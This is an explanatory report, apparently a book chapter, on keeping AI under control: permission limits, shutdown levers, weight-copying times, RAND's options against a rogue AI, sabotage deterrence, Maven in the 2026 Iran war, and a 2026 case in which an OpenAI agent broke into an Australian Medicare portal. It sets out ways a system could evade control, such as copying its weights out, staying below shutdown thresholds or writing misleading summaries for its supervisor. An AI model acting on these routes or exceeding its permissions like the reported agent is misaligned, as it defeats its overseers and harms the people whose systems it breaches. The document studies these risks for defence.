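An agency can withhold a password from an AI system, but the system could steal it, trick an employee into revealing it or find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions. A list of permissions shows only what people meant to allow, and AI agents exceeded their permissions several times in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have important advantages. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings, place several barriers in its way and use AI to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Google, for instance, has used language models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Physical barriers are less vulnerable to a clever opponent than passwords. The one-way link in the grid example cannot carry a command back to the control centre, though it does not protect against bad advice.

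In the joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI 2027* agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* still considers alignment essential for very advanced AI, because it expects other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

Some AI systems will also belong to people who don't want to limit them. A criminal who runs a model on his own computer can give it whatever access he has himself. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen the defences around possible targets, for example by filtering suspicious emails and screening orders for materials that someone could use to make a biological weapon. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, as a single national project would, because they think such restrictions would be very hard to enforce and would create single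 points of failure. They cautiously suggest that governments encourage competition and openly available models. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course.

### Points that evidence could decide

Researchers could better test the prediction about persuasion by paying participants a substantial sum to keep a secret, then comparing how often an AI and a trained negotiator got it out of them. To test unauthorised access, a security team could give an agent a restricted account on a replica of a grid's control network, and let the defenders use an equally capable AI. Governments could study competitive pressure by recording which permissions agencies granted to AI each year and which they withdrew. If agencies kept adding permissions and withdrew none, even after accidents, the claim that institutions can limit AI's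 authority would look much weaker.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests as models improve. If the original authors gave a system good marks, that would be evidence that recursive self-improvement was closer than Kapoor and colleagues think. It would not show that the system could escape its limits. The tests of persuasion and access are more relevant to that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say their framework would prove wrong or no longer useful if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. In November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* authors thought such AI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so that forecast already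 looks too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know how people would control AI more advanced than the systems they describe. They compare the task to predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

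## Shutdown, network cuts and sabotage as means of control

If an AI system gets around the limits on its authority, a government can still act against the chips it runs on. Those chips are in a building somewhere, and the government can send police to that building, cut off its electricity or, as a last resort, bomb it. Software cannot run without electricity, however intelligent it is. How much this helps depends on whether officials know which building to target and act before the system has copied itself elsewhere.

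### Three places to stop an AI system

People can withhold the chips a system needs, stop the model while it is running, or shut down the data centre that houses it.

| Lever | Who can use it | How soon it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Governments that license exports, and the few companies that design and make chips | Months to years | Chips that developers already have |
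| The running model | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes | Copies that other people have downloaded or stolen |
| Power, network and buildings | Data centre operators, power and telecoms companies, or police and soldiers if these refuse | Minutes from inside, possibly days from outside | Data centres in other countries |

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A handful of governments acting together could therefore deny new chips to almost any developer. But chips last for years, and a developer that already had 100,000 of them could keep using them long after an embargo began, so export controls do more to slow the development of future systems than to restrain existing ones. Governments could also require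 chips to report their location, which would help them work out where an escaped system might be running.

The developer can act fastest if it hosts the model itself. A government usually has to act through the developer. In the European Union, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, regulators can require a company to withdraw a model or restrict access to it. In some circumstances they can also ask other companies to block the interfaces through which people use an AI system. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses, but it needs national authorities to enter premises by force.

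A technician at the data centre can switch off the machines in minutes. Cutting the power supply from outside may take much longer to shut them down, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or more of fuel. Disconnecting the network cables may be a better first step, because it stops the system from acting on the outside world but leaves the machines on for investigators to examine.

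These times don't include how long people take to decide. RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, ran an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, about a week later in the game. *Infinite Potential*, the RAND series that includes the exercise, lists correct attribution as a key need for shaping the international response. Attribution also matters for shutdown, because officials who think a foreign army is attacking them are unlikely to start by switching off American data centres.

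### Triggers and safe states

*Regulating AI Agents* identifies a weakness in kill switches, which shut a system down when certain events occur. Somebody has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works on its own in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a ministry lets an AI agent buy supplies, with a switch that shuts the agent down if it spends more than $1 million in an hour. If the agent gives its password to a company's agent, the switch does not operate, because the ministry's agent has spent nothing.

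A person can press a switch without a list of triggers, but only after noticing a problem, and Wiener worried that people would notice too late. Officials also need to know how bad a problem must be before they act. In a study for RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk.

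The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. At level 2, worrying behaviour appears only occasionally in systems that people are using. At level 3, several incidents show the same pattern in different places. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

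A government that waited until level 5 to shut down a system would probably find that the switch no longer worked, while one that acted at level 2 might shut down useful systems every few weeks. Level 3 seems a sensible compromise, though a capable system might avoid shutdown by staying just below it.

Making shutdown the default would help with some of these problems. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's fail-safe approach, a system could stop unless an official renewed its permission, so nobody would have to predict every event that should stop it. It would also stop if an attack cut the official off. But if something was wrong and the official didn't notice, they would renew the permission and the system would keep running.

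A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, which must be one that people know is safe. If an AI agent that pays benefits goes wrong on Monday and staff restore Sunday's records on Tuesday, they recover the data but not the money that people have already spent, and they do not undo the eviction of a tenant whose payment never arrived. Staff also have to know when the trouble began. If someone tampered with the model in March and nobody noticed until June, the backup from May has the same fault.

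The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that brings them to a halt in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this naive for AI agents, partly because it assumes that stopping or reversing their actions is technically feasible. The law also requires the company that supplies a system to design the means of oversight, but it does not clearly oblige the organisation that uses the system to put complex ones into practice. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

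Switching off some systems is unsafe. An AI that balances a power grid, for example, has to hand over to a replacement before it stops, and engineers have to build and test that replacement in advance.

### One data centre or many countries

Shutdown is most reliable when a system runs in a single data centre with no outside connection. A more capable system might be better at talking the staff out of shutting it down, but its capability makes no difference once they do.

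The position changes when somebody copies the weights, or the system copies them itself. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the data centre has a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Since there are 8 bits in a byte, copying them takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. That could be less time than officials need to arrange a meeting. A developer could prevent such a quick escape by restricting the outgoing connection. If the machines could send out only one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 1,000 days. So strict a limit would suit a research system better than one that serves millions of customers, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

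A copied model can sit on a disk without using any electricity. Cutting the power to every data centre that runs it would leave that file intact, and someone could start it again later. The authorities would therefore have to find every copy. If they have a 95% chance of finding each one, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding all of 20 copies is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. With 100 copies it is about 0.6%.

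The search might be less hopeless than these figures make it look, because an inactive file does no harm. Running a large model well takes a lot of expensive chips, which an escaped system would have to rent or steal. Unpaid bills, suspicious payments or sudden changes in the use of a data centre could reveal it. Tracking computing resources, which Somani and colleagues recommend, would make such clues easier to find. The system would probably also have much less computing power than it had at its developer's data centre.

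The AI system would have fewer of these weaknesses if a foreign government had stolen its weights and wanted to run them. That government could supply the chips and electricity and guard the building. The United States could not stop the system by giving an order to an American company, but it could bargain with the foreign government, threaten it or attack it.

### RAND's study of worldwide countermeasures

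In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and poses a likely and imminent catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He examines only what the United States could do on its own, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He therefore excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, and his pessimism does not apply to an ordinary shutdown.

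The most drastic of his three options is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, whose fast first component would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components.

Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would disable. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. One explosion might affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would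 take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the AI's computers. That could cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also leave people without power and communications when they needed them to fight it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to be met all at once, especially worldwide. If officials know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut off the power there.

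The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest ones withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller ones.
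- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical target. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, along with satellites and private links, so Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection on any useful timescale is impossible.

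Any effective internet shutdown would also interrupt banking, public safety, industrial equipment and military communications. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so the rogue AI could not use it. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would do less damage to infrastructure than the first two options, although vermin that kept evolving might be hard to remove afterwards.

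The hunter would bring back the original problem of control, because it would need to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since it could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for capacity. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

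He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only if everything else had failed. The AI tools come first because a tool that spreads through the internet cannot pursue the rogue AI once the network is down. He thinks even all three together might not be enough. He does not test any of them, and he says little about how capable the rogue AI would be. The measures might stop a clumsy system that depended on ordinary website names but not a cleverer one.

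### Mutual sabotage

A country that can shut down its own systems may still be in danger from someone else's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will respond by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

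They consider how a rival would see the project. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to building a superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, they may gain an overwhelming advantage over China. If they lose control, the system may endanger everyone, including people in China. The Chinese government has a reason to stop the project in either case. A promise to keep the system under control would not reassure the Chinese government, since it also fears a superintelligence that obeys the Americans. An American government would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

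Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The state that feels threatened could climb a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil training runs.
3. Attack its data centres or their power supply openly by cyberattack.
4. Destroy these sites with missiles or bombs.
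5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, and risk a wider war.

They think sabotage is already easy enough for the threat to be real. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to tell each other clearly what would provoke each step of escalation. They also want AI data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and more transparency about what happens inside them. Under stable deterrence, neither side would start a project that the other would feel forced to destroy.

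The name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Both schemes depend on each side remaining vulnerable. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to retaliate after it, so its weapons must survive. But a state that sabotages an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to respond. The AI projects must therefore stay vulnerable. A country that moved its data centres deep underground would weaken the deterrent, even if it only meant to protect them from accidents.

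Critics doubt that states could agree on what should provoke an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepts the description of the strategic problem but argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI development is gradual. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard fully automated AI research as especially dangerous, so it might serve as a red line. But if AI did 50% of a laboratory's research one year and 80% the next, a rival would have to decide when to act, and the laboratory might dispute the percentages.

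*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes clearer communication as the remedy, which would help states understand each other's threats but not determine where the danger begins. A limit on the number of chips in one training run would be easier to check, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work.

Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can tell when a country crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's proponents acknowledge. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Developers could divide a project among several sites, or discover a method that needs far fewer chips. The proponents recommend espionage and more transparency, which should work fairly well for large, known data centres but much less well for a site that a government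 has hidden.

The scheme could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that sabotage would be hard to attribute, and that it is uncertain whether it would work or whether the victim could retaliate. Training runs sometimes fail because of faulty hardware, so a government might mistake an accident for an attack, or blame the wrong country for a real one. If the developer had copies of the weights elsewhere, destroying a data centre might delay the project by only a few months. MIRI questions whether the threat would be credible. A president might hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a project that could still fail on its own.

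In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would be tempted to attack with or without an agreed scheme, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into deterrence. This is a strong reply if the temptation is as great as they think. Wildeford doubts that the standoff would work as they describe. If he is right, openly threatening sabotage might make a conflict more likely.

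In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney interprets the forecast as including physical attacks on computing and on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. Under the scheme, the United States would therefore have to accept that China could disable valuable American property. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose concentrating on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

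Sabotage could at most stop a rival from building a dangerous system. It would not let either government direct such a system. It also could not deter an AI that had already escaped, because the AI might have no territory to defend, and destroying the data centre where it was trained would leave the escaped copies intact.

### Acting before the system spreads

A government has to restrict the chip supply first, because an embargo takes so long to have an effect. It also has to limit outgoing data, guard the weights and have a tested way to disconnect the network before a system is capable enough to get around its overseers. A local shutdown can then still work until the first copy of the system gets out. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and that firewalls and other ordinary cybersecurity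 measures may not be enough.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, emergency controls on computing power and planned shutdowns of infrastructure might still work, if governments had prepared them. For the second kind, he wants immediate investment in resilience, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack. A government might not know at the start which kind of incident it faced, so it would need both kinds of preparation.

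Preparation could also turn some of RAND's unilateral options into joint ones. The three root-server organisations based outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. American officials could negotiate an emergency procedure with them now, but would probably not have time during a crisis. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, a shared definition of loss of control, and better information sharing between companies and governments. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

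Acting early means acting on weak evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on the cost of a false alarm. If an intervention would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth making when

p × D > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, D is the damage it would cause and C is the cost of intervening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape would cause $1 trillion of damage. If disconnecting one data centre for a day costs $20 million, officials should do it even when the chance of an escape is only one in 50,000. If they wait until the system has spread and only a worldwide internet shutdown costing $500 billion is left, they need to be more than 50% sure, and the shutdown might not work.

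Switching off an AI system becomes more expensive as a state comes to rely on it. If disconnecting the data centre also stopped essential public services and cost $10 billion a day, the threshold would rise from one in 50,000 to one in 100.

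## Military dependence on AI in the 2026 Iran war

Switching off an AI system is especially damaging when people are using it to fight a war. The US military relied heavily on AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers kept full legal authority over their strikes, so the war is a good case to examine for signs of passive loss of control.

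### What Maven does

The military's main AI tool in the war was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a map that combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result in one program. Officers used to need eight or nine systems for this.

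Maven also includes a language model, which at the start of the war was Anthropic's Claude. It can summarise documents, answer questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

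People approved the strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for fixed targets such as military bases. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that it has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and other reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

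### One target every 86 seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the average pace was

86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

This does not mean that somebody had 86 seconds to think about each target. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start before the war does. Suppose 20 reviewers each put in 24 hours of work over the two days before the strikes. Each target would then get

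20 × 24 hours / 1,000 = 0.48 hours

or about 29 minutes. With 200 reviewers it would get nearly five hours. Early review is less useful for targets that appear only after the bombing starts, and an approval can go out of date if civilians move in afterwards.

Results from army exercises in 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of how much human attention each target gets. A targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller team therefore does about one hour of work for every 100 the older team did. Most of the older team's work was clerical, though. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such technology people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq team, about three of its 100 hours went on analysis. Even if the Maven team spent its whole hour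 on analysis, that would be only a third of the Iraq team's analysis time.

These figures are rough, and better tools may make an hour of analysis more productive. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time and that this will lead to mistakes.

Feldstein also thinks that American leaders mistook the number of strikes for progress towards winning. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Wiener had worried about a war machine that achieved a high score while harming the nation. If Feldstein is right, people can also confuse a high score with success when a machine makes that score very easy to raise.

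### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

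The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Other outlets have summarised its findings:

1. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. Some analysts noticed, but Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, reports that the main targeting database never included the change.
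2. Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
3. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
4. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

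Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dataconomy, citing the BBC, quotes the head of Palantir's British business as saying of responsibility for military operations, "That's not our role". In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (2026). Amnesty International USA accused him of being quick to shift the blame to the military.

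In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, might have revealed the school. This account is fairly compatible with Bloomberg's, since both begin with people who failed to update a record, but they differ over how much Maven's recommendation influenced the people who approved the strike.

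The Pentagon's findings might settle that, but it had not published them by 26 November. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. Donald Trump said in late June that he had not read the report, adding "I don't think it was us", according to Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand for publication in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

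The case provides little evidence about superintelligence, because Maven had no aims of its own and a person with an internet connection could have found its error. But it shows how approval can fail as a check. Sienicki and Sienicki set four conditions for human reviewers. These reviewers had the authority to intervene and a way to stop the strike, but their evidence was wrong and they may not have had enough time. If a recommendation and the information used to check it come from the same outdated record, a second look will probably confirm the mistake.

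Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that, whoever made the decision, the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The inquiry was such a check, but outsiders can learn little from it while it remains secret.

### From speed to dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes deterrence by sabotage and also explains how an army or an economy could lose control of AI systems that never disobey. The argument is general, and the war offers some evidence on each step.

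The argument begins with one side using AI to act faster, which forces its rivals to do the same or fall behind. People cannot manage operations at that pace, so they bring in more AI. The war supports this step quite well. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". An officer who slowed down to check each recommendation would give up some of that advantage. Also in March, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme.

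Reliance then erodes the skills that people would need to check the AI or replace it. Suppose an army has 200 analysts who can build a target list by hand, 15% of them leave each year, and it trains no new ones because the software does the job. After five years it has

200 × 0.85^5 ≈ 89

of them left. The evidence from the war is thin here. Targeting teams have become much smaller, but nobody has published a test of whether American officers could still run a comparable campaign without Maven. The cuts to the civilian-harm team were a choice by officials, and AI need not have had anything to do with them.

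Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a government eventually could not remove AI from its military without endangering the country, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested part of this claim in 2026. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

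Claude was the only language model that Maven had been using, and the military reportedly kept using it in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply turn on other models because integrating them into classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* cites a government court filing that says Maven now uses Grok. The government could therefore replace a supplier it distrusted, though not immediately. Switching to another AI is much easier than doing without one.

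None of these steps is inevitable. A government could keep enough analysts in practice, or limit AI's authority as Narayanan and Kapoor propose. Armed forces also have their own reason to preserve old skills, since an enemy may attack their computers. For example, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because GPS might fail in a war. But keeping such skills costs money every year and seems wasteful until a system fails. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect control to disappear through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and they themselves call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength.

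### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from governments to the people they govern. It argues that states listen to their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Rulers who mistreat their citizens risk strikes, falling revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, states would lose a reason to care what citizens want, even if elections continued on schedule.

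If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that stops half of all paid work cuts its revenue by 40% while the strike lasts. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and the share from wages falls to 20%, the same strike cuts revenue by only 10%, so citizens have much less bargaining power even though their rights haven't changed.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments are often less responsive to taxpayers because they need them less. Norway is an exception, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, but its democratic institutions were strong before anyone found the oil. That suggests citizens should secure protections against a largely automated state while the state still depends on them.

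The Iran war shows that voters can still punish a government for an unpopular war fought with the help of AI. O'Connor reports that Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterms. However, voters had not seen the Pentagon's findings on Minab when they voted.

### An intelligence agency that monitors chats

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer a way to find where a particular organisation might lose control of AI. Their method, from safety engineering, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as intended. One of their examples is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

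The method describes a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out on whatever is being controlled, and a sensor reports the results. The controller decides what to do next by applying rules to its picture of the situation, which engineers call a process model. In the table, the controller is a human supervisor, and she controls the AI agent. The particular failures are invented.

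| Part of the loop | In the agency | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Logs and summaries that go to the supervisor | The agent writes the summaries and omits cases it was unsure about |
| Delay | The time before a report arrives | A monthly audit finds a fault three weeks after it began |
| Process model | What the supervisor believes the agent is doing | She thinks it reads only suspects' chats, but an update has widened its search |
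| Decision rules | When the supervisor intervenes | She waits for complaints, but people do not know that the agency is watching them |
| Actuator | The means of changing the agent's instructions | Her order reaches some copies of the agent but not others |
| Controlled process | The agent and the chats it monitors | Suspects adopt new slang, and the agent starts to miss plots |

The first three failures leave the supervisor with missing, late or mistaken information, so she could have complete authority to stop the agent without knowing that she should. At Minab, the sensor worked, since satellites had photographed the school and some analysts had noticed it. The process model failed because the database that officers relied on still listed the site as military.

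Repairing the feedback can take a lot of work. If the supervisor reads only the messages that the agent flags, she will see its false alarms but not the plots it misses. To find those, she has to read some of the messages it ignored. If one ignored message in 10,000 matters, she would have to read about 10,000 on average to find one. At a minute each, that would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. She could use a second AI system to search for them, but then she would need feedback on that system too.

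Barrett and colleagues do not address alignment, and they call it an open question whether their framework would apply to a superintelligence. The framework works best when failures are accidental. A deceptive agent could make its summaries look complete, so the supervisor would need at least one source of information that the agent could not alter.

### Older military automation

Armed forces have managed very fast machines for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without human approval, because a person would be too slow. The crew decides in advance when to switch it to automatic and can switch it off again. By this reasoning, Maven is another fast machine that officers can learn to use within limits.

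The record of such machines is good enough to take the reply seriously, but it includes disasters. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Human judgement also failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Requiring a human decision would therefore not have prevented the worst of these cases.

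Phalanx has a much narrower job than Maven. It defends one ship against fast-approaching objects, and the crew learns within seconds whether it worked. Maven helps choose what to attack across a whole country, and a mistake may take months to establish.

AI could make strikes more accurate and still lead to more mistakes, if it also lets an army strike more often. Suppose an army used to make 100 strikes a day and 2% hit the wrong target. With AI it makes 1,000 a day and 1% hit the wrong target. Its error rate has halved, but mistaken strikes have risen from two a day to ten.

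### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders disagreed publicly about whether people should deliberately give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

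Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

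Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a single car, whose passenger still chooses the destination. It is harder to apply to a government that delegates thousands of connected tasks. A system that recommends most of the targets in a war, rather than just one, goes some way towards deciding how the country fights it. The public argument was about a deliberate transfer of power, but in the process that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, officials could keep opposing such a transfer while approving, one at a time, the decisions that brought it about.

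## The Medicare breach and other incidents of 2026

The officers who used Maven knew which AI system they were relying on, but in June 2026 an AI agent that nobody in the Australian government had heard of broke into a government data portal. The prime minister's office did not find out for three months. Such delays matter a good deal for control, because a government can't respond to an agent that exceeds its permissions until it knows this has happened.

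### Three months from the breach to the prime minister

OpenAI asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

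| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
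| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 96 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises, and the government orders a review of outdated computer systems | 102 |
| 10 November | The government proposes new rules for AI companies | 144 |

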